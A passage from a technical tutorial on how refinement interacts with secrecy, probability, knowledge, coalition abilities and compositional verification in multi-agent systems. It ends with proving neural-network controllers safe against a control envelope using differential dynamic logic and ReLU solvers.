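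Trace inclusion preserves a hyperproperty if every subset of a permitted set of runs is also permitted. Requirements on every pair of runs meet this condition, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that violates them. For example, trace inclusion preserves the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. This requirement also protects the secret, but the specification must then fix the public outputs for any given public inputs.

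Requirements of the form "for every run there is another run" may not survive refinement, because a refinement can remove the other run. *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* points out that trace inclusion has this form, since every concrete run needs a matching abstract run. A proof of trace inclusion therefore remains valid if someone refines the implementation further, but may fail if someone removes behaviour from the specification.

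*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows a less obvious leak in a program with three threads that share a stack. One thread pushes 0 and later pops an item, and another pushes 1 and later pops an item. The third waits until both have pushed, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit. A scheduler decides which thread runs next. If every stack operation is a single step, no scheduler can ensure that the item the first thread pops always equals the secret bit.

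A well-known concurrent stack refines this one-step stack but removes an item in several steps. A thread first reads how far the stack extends and then searches downwards from there. The scheduler can pause both removals after the first step, while the stack contains only 0 and 1, and then let the third thread read the secret. Whichever thread resumes first gets the 1 and the other gets the 0, so the scheduler can make the first thread's item equal the secret by choosing which thread resumes first.

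To exclude this, Attiya and Enea define strong observational refinement. A deterministic scheduler resolves the system's own choices based on everything that has happened so far, but leaves the program's inputs and coin tosses open. C strongly refines A if, for every program and every such scheduler with C, some scheduler for the same program with A produces exactly the same set of observations. Any hyperproperty that the program has with A under every scheduler then also holds with C. For finite traces, they prove that C strongly refines A exactly when a forward simulation exists.

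*On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) shows that forward simulation alone is not sufficient for infinite runs, and proposes a "progressive" version that is. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim later weakened this version to a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

The device that copies its secret bit does not contradict these results, even though it has a forward simulation to its specification and still leaks. Attiya and Enea require secrecy under every scheduler, including one that knows the secret. Such a scheduler can make the specification's output match the secret too, so the specification was never secret in their sense. The designer has to decide what the free choice of output means. If an attacker may influence it, the specification is already insecure. If it is supposed to be independent of the secret, the specification has to state this, and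 later refinements have to preserve it.

### Coin tosses and late choices

Refinement can also change probabilities. In the earlier barrier example, the specification makes a hidden choice of which cart will cross as soon as the barrier opens, while the design leaves the choice open until a cart crosses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after the barrier opens but before a cart crosses, and an adversary who controls the choice wants A to cross after heads and B after tails. The adversary succeeds half the time under the specification, because it has to choose before the toss, but always succeeds under the design, because it can wait for the result.

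Both systems have the same four traces, one for each combination of coin and cart, so each refines the other. No forward simulation exists from the design to the specification, because forward simulation, unlike trace inclusion, depends on what was still undecided when the coin was tossed. A backward simulation proves the refinement correct but doesn't preserve the probability.

Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, found this problem in standard algorithms for shared data. These algorithms are linearizable, which means each operation appears to happen at a single moment between its start and end, even if it takes several steps.

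In one example, a shared register contains the value 1. A writer writes 2, tosses a coin to get 0 or 2, and writes the result. A reader reads the register once, and the adversary tries to minimize the value read. If each read and write is a single step, the adversary can't bring the expected value below 1. Reading before both writes gives 1, and reading after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

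Now suppose the register consists of several bits, numbered from 0, and its value is the number of the lowest bit that is set. To write v, the writer sets bit v and then clears all lower bits. The reader searches upwards until it finds a set bit, then checks the lower bits again on the way down in case one has changed. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. The reader searches upwards and finds that bit 0 is clear and bit 1 is set.
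2. The writer carries out both writes.
3. The reader checks bit 0 again.

If the coin gave 0, bit 0 is now set and the reader returns 0. If the coin gave 2, bit 0 is clear and the reader returns 1. The expected return value is therefore 1/2. The read appears to happen after both writes in the first case and before them in the second, so its apparent time depends on a later coin toss.

The adversary in this example fixes its schedule in advance, without seeing the coin, so the effect can occur even when message delays and processor speeds are independent of the agents' random choices. For example, a negotiation protocol that relies on random tie-breaking could become biased when a developer replaces one-step operations with correct but slower ones.

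Golab and colleagues propose strong linearizability as a remedy. It requires that once part of a run has determined an order of operations, later events only add to the end of that order. Then an adversary that sees every coin toss immediately gains nothing from the implementation, and no weaker condition guarantees this in general. Attiya and Enea show that an implementation of one-step operations is strongly linearizable exactly when a forward simulation exists, so strong linearizability is the same condition that preserves hyperproperties.

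The remedy has limits. Golab and colleagues prove that no comparable general condition, even a less demanding one, exists for adversaries that can't see the result of an agent's coin toss until the agent next uses shared data. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (2021) notes that strongly linearizable implementations are impossible in several important cases. It proposes adding random choices inside the implementation instead, to reduce the adversary's influence.

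Attiya and Enea instead change the specification. One of their examples is an operation that reads a whole array while others are changing it. The usual algorithm reads the array repeatedly until two successive readings agree. It doesn't strongly refine a specification that copies the array in one step, but it does strongly refine one that makes several one-step copies and returns any of them. This second specification shows that the choice of which copy to return may come late, so probabilities calculated from it also hold for the algorithm.

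### What an agent knows

In the usual formal definition, an agent knows a fact at some point of a run if the fact is true at every point, in any run, that the agent can't distinguish from the current one. Knowledge therefore depends on which other runs are possible, so refinement can change what an agent knows by removing runs.

Suppose cart A observes only its own crossings. Under the bridge specification, when A enters for the second time, it can't know whether B has crossed in the meantime. In a design where the carts strictly take turns, A does know, because the design rules out every run in which B hasn't crossed. The property "A doesn't know whether B has crossed" therefore no longer holds, even though A has no new sensor and has received no information about B.

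Removing runs can't destroy agent A's knowledge of an ordinary fact if A observes as much as before, because it only removes possible counterexamples. However, it can end an agent's ignorance, and then no other agent can know that the agent is ignorant. For example, A may know that B doesn't know a secret, but a refinement can reveal the secret to B.

Refinement is especially awkward when a guard depends on what an agent knows. Suppose A may enter a bridge if it knows that the bridge is empty, but it can't see the bridge. As long as B might be crossing at any time, A never knows that the bridge is empty, so it never enters. A later refinement strengthens B's guard so that B never crosses. A now knows that the bridge is empty and may enter, which means the refinement has weakened A's guard. A proof that checks one action at a time would not detect this change.

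Kai Engelhardt, Ron van der Meyden and Yoram Moses developed a refinement framework for such programs around 2000. It uses local propositions, conditions that depend only on an agent's own state. The designer can replace "A knows that the bridge is empty" with a local proposition that, in every possible run, implies the bridge is empty, such as "A holds the token and is off the bridge". The implication is an invariant, so it survives when later refinements remove runs.

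### What a coalition can enforce

Specifications for agents sometimes state what an agent or group must be able to bring about, whatever the others do. For example, an ambulance should be able to make sure it crosses the bridge first. Ordinary refinement doesn't preserve such abilities because it doesn't record who makes each choice.

Suppose carts A and B are both waiting. The specification lets A decide who goes first, but the implementation lets B decide. Both systems have the same two traces, and each simulates the other step by step. Yet only the specification lets A enforce that it goes first.

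In 1998, Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced alternating simulation to deal with this. Choose a coalition of agents. In an abstract state x, the coalition makes a joint move a, the other agents make a joint move c, and together these lead to the state δ(x, a, c). In a concrete state y, the moves b and d lead to δ′(y, b, d). Related states must look the same to an observer, and the relation R must satisfy

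R(x, y) ⇒ ∀a ∃b ∀d ∃c. R(δ(x, a, c), δ′(y, b, d))

For every abstract move of the coalition, there must be a concrete move such that, whatever the other agents do in response, they could have brought about a matching result in the abstract system. The coalition can therefore follow any abstract strategy in the concrete system, one move at a time.

In the example, A is the coalition and its abstract move is "A goes first". A has no real choice in the implementation, so B may respond with "B goes first". In the abstract system, no response by B gives this result, so the condition fails.

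If the coalition is empty, a and b disappear from the formula, and every concrete step must have a matching abstract step. This is ordinary forward simulation without stuttering. If the coalition contains all agents, c and d disappear instead, and the concrete system must match every abstract step. If the coalition contains only some of the agents, the designer may remove options from outsiders but not options that the coalition needs.

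The coalition may also gain new options, so alternating simulation doesn't guarantee trace inclusion. A designer who wants to preserve A's abilities and the safety of the bridge has to prove both relations. The definition assumes agents can see the whole state. A cart that can't see the other one may be unable to follow a strategy that depends on the other's position.

### Fair shares and average times

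Many goals for multi-agent systems concern averages or comparisons between agents, and whether they survive refinement depends on how the designer formulates them. "Every waiting cart eventually crosses" is a trace property, meaning a property of single runs, while "Both carts are equally likely to go first" is not, because it compares how often different runs occur. Attiya and Enea make the same distinction for response times, where a limit on the average within each run is a trace property but a limit on the average over all runs is not.

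Suppose a specification allows a robot to take between 2 and 10 minutes for each delivery. A simulation of the abstract model that chooses a whole number of minutes at random gives a mean of 6 minutes. An implementation that always takes 10 minutes is still a correct refinement, because the specification doesn't require that mean, which came from how the simulator resolved the nondeterminism.

One solution is to replace the goal with a stricter property of single runs. For the bridge, the designer could require that the numbers of crossings by A and B never differ by more than one. This is a safety property, so it survives refinement, and together with the termination obligation it excludes every policy that starves a cart. But it also makes B wait if A has no reason to cross.

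Another solution is to set a limit on the expected time that must hold under every scheduler. The delivery specification fails a limit of 6 minutes because a scheduler can choose 10 minutes every time. The designer then has to narrow the specification until the limit holds. Any strong refinement will then preserve the limit if an observer can see the delivery times. If neither solution is practical, the designer has to calculate or measure the final design's average once the agents' policies are fixed, and again whenever a policy changes.

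## Can each agent be verified separately?

Suppose the supplier of cart B rewrites the cart's software. Every proof so far has covered the whole system, so someone would have to check the other agents again too. To avoid this, the designer has to divide the global model into agents and fix what each agent may rely on. Separate teams can then refine their own agents, provided they leave certain things unchanged.

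### Splitting a model at shared actions

Butler's *Incremental Design of Distributed Systems with Event-B* divides a model by its variables, so that each variable belongs to exactly one component. An action that uses variables from two components is split into two halves, one for each component, which the components carry out together as a single step. The step can occur only when the guards of both halves hold.

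This method can replace the token that both carts could read with a radio message. Each cart gets a flag that is true while it holds the token, and the radio gets a variable m, which names the cart that a token message is travelling to or is empty. The old action *pass* becomes two actions:

- *send(i)* has the guard "cart i holds the token and is off the bridge". Its effect is to clear the flag of cart i and set m to the other cart.
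- *receive(i)* has the guard m = i. Its effect is to empty m and set the flag of cart i.

*Send* implements *pass*, and *receive* is a stuttering action. The limit on passes needs one more flag in each cart. In the split model, cart A's half of *send(A)* tests and clears A's own flag, while the radio's half sets m to B. Neither cart reads the other's variables.

The two halves of a shared action can also exchange values. In Butler's main example, one agent sends a file to another through a separate component for messages in transit. This component has to record the file's size but cannot read the sender's file. Butler therefore adds a parameter s to the shared action. The sender's half requires s to equal the file's size, and the component's half accepts any natural number and stores it.

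Let M ∥ N be the combination of components M and N, and let traces now be sequences of named actions instead of states. Then

tr(M′) ⊆ tr(M) and tr(N′) ⊆ tr(N) ⇒ tr(M′ ∥ N′) ⊆ tr(M ∥ N)

A sequence is a trace of the combination exactly when each component's part of it is a trace of that component. Therefore, removing traces from a component can only remove traces from the combination. Silva and Butler's *Shared Event Composition/Decomposition in Event-B* also derives this result from the proof obligations for single steps.

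Each team may replace its own variables freely, but the shared actions must still match. A team can replace a shared parameter with a richer one, as Butler does in replacing the size s with a structured message, but it must define how to recover the old value from the new one.

The split also removes some information. The invariant that only one token exists involves variables of both carts and the radio, so it doesn't belong to any single component. It still holds for the whole system because the designer proved it before the split, but a later proof about cart A alone can't use it.

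More seriously, the theorem covers only safety. Suppose two carts must meet at the north or the south gate to transfer a load, and the meeting is a shared action with the gate as its parameter. One team strengthens its cart's guard to allow only the north gate, and the other allows only the south. Each cart's traces are still traces of its abstract version, but the carts never meet. Policies strengthen guards too, so they can cause the same kind of deadlock.

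Butler leaves deadlock and convergence out of these lecture notes. The process algebra CSP has a stricter form of refinement that also covers which actions a component may refuse, and it would reject both changes. Silva and Butler refer to this theory, but the proof obligations in their theorem don't include a condition on refusals. A designer who uses the theorem has to check termination on the combined system.

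### Splitting a model at shared variables

Jean-Raymond Abrial's method divides the actions instead and lets components share variables. In the one-pass token design, cart A's position is private, and both carts share the token t and the number p of passes left. Cart A's component contains A's own actions and external actions, which imitate what B can do to the shared variables. For example, the external version of *pass(B)* has the guard t = B and p = 1, and gives the token to A.

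Cart A's team can now prove on its own that A is on the bridge only while it holds the token. A's own actions preserve this invariant, and the external actions do too, because B can give the token away only while holding it. B's team proves the same for B. Since only one cart can hold the token at a time, the carts are never on the bridge together.

However, neither team may change the shared variables or the external actions. *Decomposition Tool for Event-B*, by Silva, Pascal and colleagues, describes an extension of the Rodin tool that labels both "DO NOT REFINE". According to the Event-B wiki's *Decomposition Plug-in User Guide*, the tool reports an error if a later version of a model adds a parameter or a guard to an external action. If A's team added the guard "only if A is waiting" to the external action *pass(B)*, A's proofs could rely on a condition that B's software doesn't ensure.

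In principle, all teams could replace a shared variable in the same way. *Modelling and Analysing the Landing Gear System* (2018) requires components to refine external actions identically, so the teams have to coordinate again.

These restrictions affect real projects. *Lessons Learned/Sharing the Experience of Developing a Metro System Case Study* (2012) reports choosing shared actions mainly to keep the variables free for refinement. In *Model-Driven Development of High-Assurance Active Medical Devices* (2017), neither method worked for a dialysis machine, because every component had to use and refine the alarm variable, but one method prohibits sharing it and the other refining it.

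Silva and colleagues recommend splitting a model by shared actions for systems that exchange messages and by shared variables for parallel algorithms. Splitting the model too early may leave a team unable to refine its component without knowing more about the others, while splitting it too late means most of the work has already been done on the large model.

### Contracts between agents

An external action is an assumption about the other agents. Assume-guarantee contracts make such assumptions explicit, without requiring a global model to split. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces. A contains the traces in which the agent's surroundings behave as assumed, and G contains those in which the agent does what it must. Let M be the set of traces that the agent's program allows, with the other agents' variables left free. The agent satisfies the contract if

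M ∩ A ⊆ G

For cart A, the assumption could be that B never takes the token while A holds it, and the guarantee could be that A is on the bridge only while holding the token.

The agent owes nothing in traces outside A, so adding all of them to G doesn't change which agents satisfy the contract. From here on, G already includes them, so the condition becomes M ⊆ G. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

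A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

Any agent that satisfies the new contract can then replace one built for the old contract. Adding a guard to an external action would strengthen the contract's assumption, so a team may not do it.

The composition of two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) is the contract (A, G) with

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ denotes all traces outside a set. The main theorem is that if M₁ satisfies the first contract and M₂ the second, then the combined system M₁ ∩ M₂ satisfies the composed contract. This follows directly from M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂. Moreover, if the surroundings meet the assumption A, then each agent's own assumption holds. Every trace of the combined system lies in G₁ ∩ G₂, so it can lie in A only if it also lies in A₁ ∩ A₂.

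Composition preserves refinement too. The designer therefore needs to prove only once that the composed contract refines the specification of the whole system, and each team can then work from its own contract. (Contracts can also guarantee a minimum probability of success, which is useful for learned policies.)

### When agents rely on each other

The theorem is less useful when the assumptions are circular. Suppose agent 1 controls the output x and agent 2 controls y, and both outputs should always be 0. Agent 1 guarantees that x is always 0 if y is, and agent 2 guarantees that y is always 0 if x is. The composed contract then assumes that at least one output is always 0. It therefore assumes away the traces in which both agents fail, which the designer wanted the verification to exclude.

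The argument works if the guarantees refer to time. Suppose that, for every n ≥ 0:

- if y is 0 in the first n states, then x is 0 in the first n + 1 states
- if x is 0 in the first n states, then y is 0 in the first n + 1 states.

For n = 0, the conditions are empty, so both outputs start at 0. If both have been 0 for n states, they are 0 in the next state. By induction, both are always 0.

The one-step delay is essential. If agent 1 guarantees only that x is 0 whenever y is 0 in the same state, and agent 2 guarantees the reverse, both outputs can be 1 from the start without breaking either guarantee.

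Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy introduced this kind of rule in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport generalised it in the 1990s. Their conditions are roughly these:

- What each agent assumes must be a safety property that follows from the safety parts of the other agents' guarantees and from the system's surroundings.
- The safety part of each agent's guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. It is also enough for it to hold as long as the assumption does, provided that neither the initial state nor any single step can violate both at once.

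A guarantee can also include liveness, but no agent can rely on another's liveness guarantee as an assumption. For example, if two agents each guarantee to act eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their guarantees. Induction over time can't rule this out, because no finite part of the run violates any property.

Agents can depend on each other for liveness if each action depends only on an earlier one. Suppose A sends its first message unconditionally, B replies to every message, and A sends another message after each reply. If the radio delivers every message, we can prove by induction on the number of messages that the exchange never stops. A similar argument works for the carts' token, because one cart holds it at the start.

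Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017), in *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, avoid the circle with a different rule. To prove a property P of n agents, they choose an assumption Aᵢ for each agent and show that:

- agent i ensures P in every run that satisfies Aᵢ
- every run that violates all n assumptions satisfies P anyway.

Any run of the whole system either satisfies some Aᵢ or violates them all, and P holds in both cases. Dai and colleagues find the assumptions automatically with a learning algorithm, which infers a finite automaton from answers to questions about which event sequences the automaton should accept.

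### Contracts for requirements that come in degrees

Agents can complete many tasks to different degrees. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) uses a temporal logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. The overall value combines the values of a local requirement for each agent and one shared requirement, which must be a safety property. The local requirements may include liveness, but each may mention only that agent's outputs and the inputs from outside the system.

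In their example, vehicles 1 and 2 transport goods to a construction site, and vehicle 3 provides a video feed. The vehicles share a requirement that, after every call, vehicle 3 and at least one transporter arrive promptly. This shared requirement counts for half of the total value, and each local requirement counts for a sixth. A transporter's local value is 0 if it breaks a basic rule, such as by regularly spending two steps in a row at its base. Otherwise, the value is 1/2 if the vehicle ever travels in bad weather and 1 if it never does.

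If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The vehicles can achieve it in three ways:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Shared | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | both transporters travel in bad weather |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | vehicle 1 answers every call and never rests |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | vehicle 2 answers every call and never rests |

The system must achieve the best total that any outputs could give for the inputs it received. This best total doesn't depend on the system's other runs, so the requirement is a property of single runs, and ordinary refinement preserves it.

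For each possible total, a decomposition contract lists the permitted ways to divide the value among the agents and includes an ordinary assume-guarantee contract in which all assumptions and guarantees are safety properties. The permitted divisions may depend on the inputs. If the other agents behave in a way that makes a permitted division possible, an agent must contribute its share and keep its guarantee. Otherwise, it must get the best possible value for its own local requirement.

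Dewes and Dimitrova prove that if every agent satisfies its part of the contract, the whole system achieves the best possible total. The proof uses induction over time, as in the example with x and y. The induction works because an agent's output depends only on earlier inputs, and because the assumptions and the shared requirement are safety properties.

Conversely, every system that achieves the best total satisfies some decomposition contract. However, the contract used to prove this prescribes each agent's exact behaviour and leaves the teams no freedom, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a useful contract exists.

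The experiments compare checking the agents separately with checking the whole system at once. Dewes and Dimitrova ran both on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| System | Agents | Separate check | Whole system | Recheck after a change to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | over 30 min | 24 s |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | over 30 min | 10 s |
| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 s | 34 s | 4 s |
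| Collaborative tasks, larger | 6 | 156 s | 289 s | 13 s |
| Robots that help each other | 3 | 1.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Robots that help each other | 5 | 15.7 s | 9.1 s | 3.1 s |

The separate check was faster in three of the six cases, including the two in which the other method ran out of time. Its clearest advantage is in rechecking after a change, which was always the fastest. The times include checking that the contract is valid, but not writing it. The experiments used at most six agents, so they provide little evidence about large teams.

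Relaxing a requirement can force the designer to revise the contract, even though a system that meets a strict requirement normally also meets a weaker one. Suppose vehicle 1 no longer loses value by travelling in bad weather, but the contract still makes vehicle 2 answer some bad-weather calls. The behaviour that was optimal before no longer is, because vehicle 1 could now answer those calls without losing value.

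### When no local specifications exist

Some specifications cannot be divided among agents without losing some of the permitted behaviour. Suppose exactly one of two carts should move, so the permitted sequences of events are a (cart A moves) and b (cart B moves). Considered alone, each cart may either move or stay still. Local specifications that permit both options for each cart also allow both carts to move, or neither.

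Dai and colleagues give the general test for whether a global specification can be split into an equivalent set of local ones. They restrict the global specification to each agent's events and then combine the results. If the combination allows more behavior than the original, no set of local specifications is exactly equivalent to the original.

The designer can then either choose a stricter specification, for example that A always moves and B never does, or let the carts communicate. Let t be a signal that both carts observe, and let the permitted sequences be a alone, or t followed by b. Cart A must either move or give the signal, and cart B must move exactly when it has received the signal. Together, these two local specifications allow exactly the permitted sequences.

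An agent may be unable to meet even a clear local specification if it can't observe the information it needs. Suppose only cart A can see a traffic light, and cart B must stop exactly when the light was red one step earlier. If the carts can't communicate, no program for B can do this, although a central controller could.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1990 that no algorithm can determine in general whether suitable programs exist, even for two agents that each receive inputs the other can't see. A temporal logic specification can force both agents to output the steps of a given computation. Neither agent knows which step the other is being asked for, so they can only satisfy the specification by outputting the real steps. Whether suitable programs exist then depends on whether the computation halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

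For agents in a row, where information flows in only one direction, it is decidable whether suitable programs exist, but the running time grows extremely fast with the number of agents. These results concern finding programs automatically. A designer can still write the programs and verify them, as in a refinement development, but has no general method to determine whether suitable programs exist.

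Dewes and Dimitrova avoid this difficulty by assuming that every agent observes all inputs and all outputs of the other agents. This is often unrealistic for physical agents, and even with full observation, an agent can't see future inputs. For example, if an agent's output must match the next input, the best value in hindsight is always 1, but no agent can reliably achieve it.

### Proofs for any number of agents

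Verifying each of three carts separately doesn't show what happens when a fourth is added. Checking only small systems can also miss faults, such as the one in Li and Smith's swarm where eight robots endlessly update their gradient numbers in response to one another.

A refinement proof can leave the number of processes open. In Butler's example, N processes each add 1 to a shared variable x, and the program then outputs x. The specification is that the output equals N. Butler represents the processes as an arbitrary finite set, so the proof holds for any finite number of them. He proves the invariant that x equals the number of processes that have finished. The program outputs x only after all N processes have finished, so the output is N.

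However, dividing such a model into individual agents is harder. *Building Correct SDN-Based Components from a Global Formal Model* (Attiogbé, 2018) used shared variables to split a model of a computer network into a controller and its switches. The switches remained together in one component because existing techniques can't divide a set of identical agents.

For the bridge, a designer can get around this by hand. The designer models one arbitrary cart, i, and represents all the others with a single external action. The action's guard is that a cart other than i holds the token, and its effect is to give the token to any cart. The proof that i is on the bridge only while it holds the token is the same as before and doesn't depend on the number of other carts. If carts i and j are both on the bridge, both must hold the single token, so i = j.

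A more automatic solution is to use a cutoff, a number c such that if a property holds for every system with up to c agents, it holds for all larger systems too. If the original token design is generalised so that a cart can pass the token to any other, three is a cutoff for the property that two carts are never on the bridge together. This is because any run in which carts i and j collide can be turned into a three-cart run in which they still collide. All the other carts are replaced with a single cart that never enters the bridge and only receives and passes on the token, and the passes among the replaced carts are left out. So if a model checker finds no collision with two or three carts, no collision is possible with any number.

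Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio have developed cutoff results for multi-agent systems since 2013. In their models, each agent follows one of a few finite templates, and properties can describe what agents know as well as what they do. The general problem is undecidable, so not every system has a usable cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio identified conditions on how agents synchronise with each other and their environment that ensure a cutoff exists, and they gave procedures for finding it in some classes of system.

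If a system meets these conditions, a model checker can complete the verification without anyone having to find an invariant. But the agents must have finitely many states, and Li and Smith's robots don't, because their positions and gradient numbers have no upper limit. Proofs over arbitrary finite sets can handle such agents, but they require someone to find the invariant.

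## Can a neural network be proved to refine an agent's specification?

The proofs so far rely on knowing which actions an agent's policy can choose. A person can usually read this off a hand-written rule, but not off the weights of a trained neural network. The proof obligation stays the same, however. Let Env(y) be the control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in state y. Let Inv be the system's invariant, and let Obs(y, o) mean that o is a possible observation in state y. The network π must then satisfy, for all y and o:

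Inv(y) ∧ Obs(y, o) ⇒ π(o) ∈ Env(y)

This extends the earlier condition that a policy may pick only actions whose guards hold. Because sensors are noisy, a single state can produce many observations, and the network's output has to be safe for each of them.

### Why there is only one step

Li and Smith needed five specifications to get from the swarm's goal to single robots, and each step had its own proof. Training a network adjusts all the weights together to raise a score, and it produces only the final weights, not a sequence of specifications.

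Versions of the network saved during training can't serve as intermediate designs. Each one computes exactly one output for each input, so it leaves no choices for a later version to settle. A later version therefore refines an earlier one only if both give the same outputs on all inputs that matter. The network's inner layers don't help much either, because a retrieve relation requires their values to have a fixed meaning, and nobody has given them one.

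The designer can still refine the envelope in small steps, but the last step, from the envelope to the finished weights, needs a single large proof. If that proof fails, the designer gets inputs for which the network is wrong, but no design decision to correct. The usual repair is more training, which can change the network's outputs on any input, so the whole proof has to be repeated.

### A car that must stop in time

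Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and it chooses its acceleration a once a second. In the next second it covers 10 + a/2 metres and reaches a speed of 10 + a. Stopping from that speed takes another (10 + a)²/10 metres. The envelope therefore permits a if

10 + a/2 + (10 + a)²/10 ≤ d

At d = 20 m, the envelope permits a = 0, which needs exactly 20 m to stop, but not a = 1, which needs 10.5 + 12.1 = 22.6 m. A network that outputs 1 even at this one input does not refine the specification. After a second, the car would be moving at 11 m/s with 9.5 m left, and even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

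The invariant is v²/10 ≤ d, which means that the car can still stop before the obstacle. After one second, the remaining distance is d − (v + a/2) and the speed is v + a, so the envelope's condition ensures that the invariant holds again. Full braking always satisfies this condition when the invariant holds, because with a = −5 the left-hand side becomes v²/10. (A car slower than 5 m/s stops within the second.) A network that stays in the envelope therefore never hits the obstacle. The proof about the envelope covers drives of any length, so the network only has to be checked for a single decision.

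That check covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, so testing a million of them may reveal a violation but can't prove the network safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for an input that violates the specification, because failing to find such an input doesn't guarantee that none exists.

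### Turning a network into a program

The car's motion was simple enough to calculate by hand. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give a method for systems with more complicated physics. They use differential dynamic logic (dL), in which a program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. The method has four steps:

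1. The designer models the system as a loop. In each round, the envelope permits some actions, the controller takes one of them, and the physical system then evolves for a limited time. A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X shows that no number of rounds leads to an unsafe state. For some systems, the designer can take this proof from the literature.
2. A technique called ModelPlex derives a formula from the envelope, the controller monitor. If a pair of old and new values satisfies the monitor, the envelope permits that change.
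3. A construction called the nondeterministic mirror turns the network into a program.
4. A solver searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but for which the network's output violates the monitor.

A network isn't a dL program, so without the mirror, "the car with this network never crashes" isn't a formula that anyone could prove. The mirror picks an arbitrary value a⁺, tests whether a⁺ = π(v, d), and sets a to a⁺ if the test succeeds. Only one value passes the test, so the mirror behaves exactly like the network. Written out in full, the test would describe every neuron, but nobody has to give this formula to the theorem prover, because the solver's answer about the network also establishes the required fact about the mirror.

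If the solver correctly reports that no such input exists, the envelope permits every decision the mirror makes in a state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant then holds in every round by induction, since the initial state satisfies it and each round preserves it because the envelope permits the decision made. The system with the network therefore refines the system with the envelope, and the safety guarantee holds for any number of rounds.

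The guarantee covers only safety, so a car that never moves would pass. It also holds only while the inputs stay within set limits. In their cruise-control example, Teuber and colleagues consider distances of up to 100 units, and their model ends any run that leaves this range. If a real car falls 150 units behind and then catches up, the proof doesn't rule out that the network set a dangerous speed in the meantime.

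### How a solver answers the query

Most of these networks consist of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and apply the ReLU function, max(0, x), to the sum. If we fix which neurons have a positive sum, the network is a linear function of its inputs.

Here is a network with two such neurons that controls the car at a speed of 10 m/s:

a = −5 + max(0, d − 10)/2 − max(0, d − 20)/2

The network brakes fully at 10 m, brakes less at larger distances, and keeps a constant speed from 20 m onwards. The simplest way to verify it is to check intervals of the distance d. For d between 14.5 and 15 m, the acceleration a is between −2.75 and −2.5. The largest value, −2.5, requires a distance of at least 14.375 m, and the smallest distance in the interval is 14.5 m, so the interval is safe. For d between 10 and 15 m, the largest a is still −2.5 but the smallest distance is 10 m, so the check fails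 even though the network is safe, and the solver has to split the interval. Splitting never succeeds near 10 m, because every interval that starts there also contains a slightly larger a that requires slightly more than 10 m.

A better method keeps track of how a depends on d. Between 10 and 20 m, only the first neuron is active, so a = d/2 − 10. Substituting this into the envelope's condition gives a required distance of 5 + d/4 + d²/40. This curve bends upward and equals d at 10 m and 20 m, so it stays below d in between. Beyond 20 m, a = 0 and the required distance is 20 m. The network is therefore safe at every distance of 10 m or more. Without the second neuron, the curve would continue past 20 m and exceed d, so every distance above 20 m would be a counterexample.

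Real solvers do this for thousands of neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe thirteen tools, many of which combine three techniques:

- The solver searches for a counterexample, for example by following the gradient of the network's output.
- It calculates bounds for each layer. If a neuron's sum x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then max(0, x) lies above the line αx, for any α between 0 and 1, and below the line u(x − l)/(u − l). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such lines to make the final bounds as tight as possible.
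- If the bounds are too loose, the solver splits the problem into two cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and calculates new bounds for each.

With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear conditions, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

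The problem is hard because a solver that can decide whether a network ever outputs 0 can also solve any logic puzzle made of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and solving these puzzles is a standard NP-complete problem. To encode a puzzle, the network takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, it calculates max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r), which is 0 if the clause holds. For each variable p, it calculates p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is 0 only if p is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution.

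The car's condition also contains a square, and standard solvers accepted only linear conditions when Teuber and colleagues developed their method. Their procedure, Mosaic, replaces curved boundaries with straight-line approximations, divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, and gives each region to a standard solver. Because the approximations can produce false alarms, Mosaic rechecks each reported counterexample. It finds the surrounding region where the network is linear, substitutes the linear function, and checks the original condition exactly, as we did for the two neurons. The only variables in this check are the network's inputs, however many neurons the network has. For one of the aircraft networks discussed below, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

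### How large can the network be?

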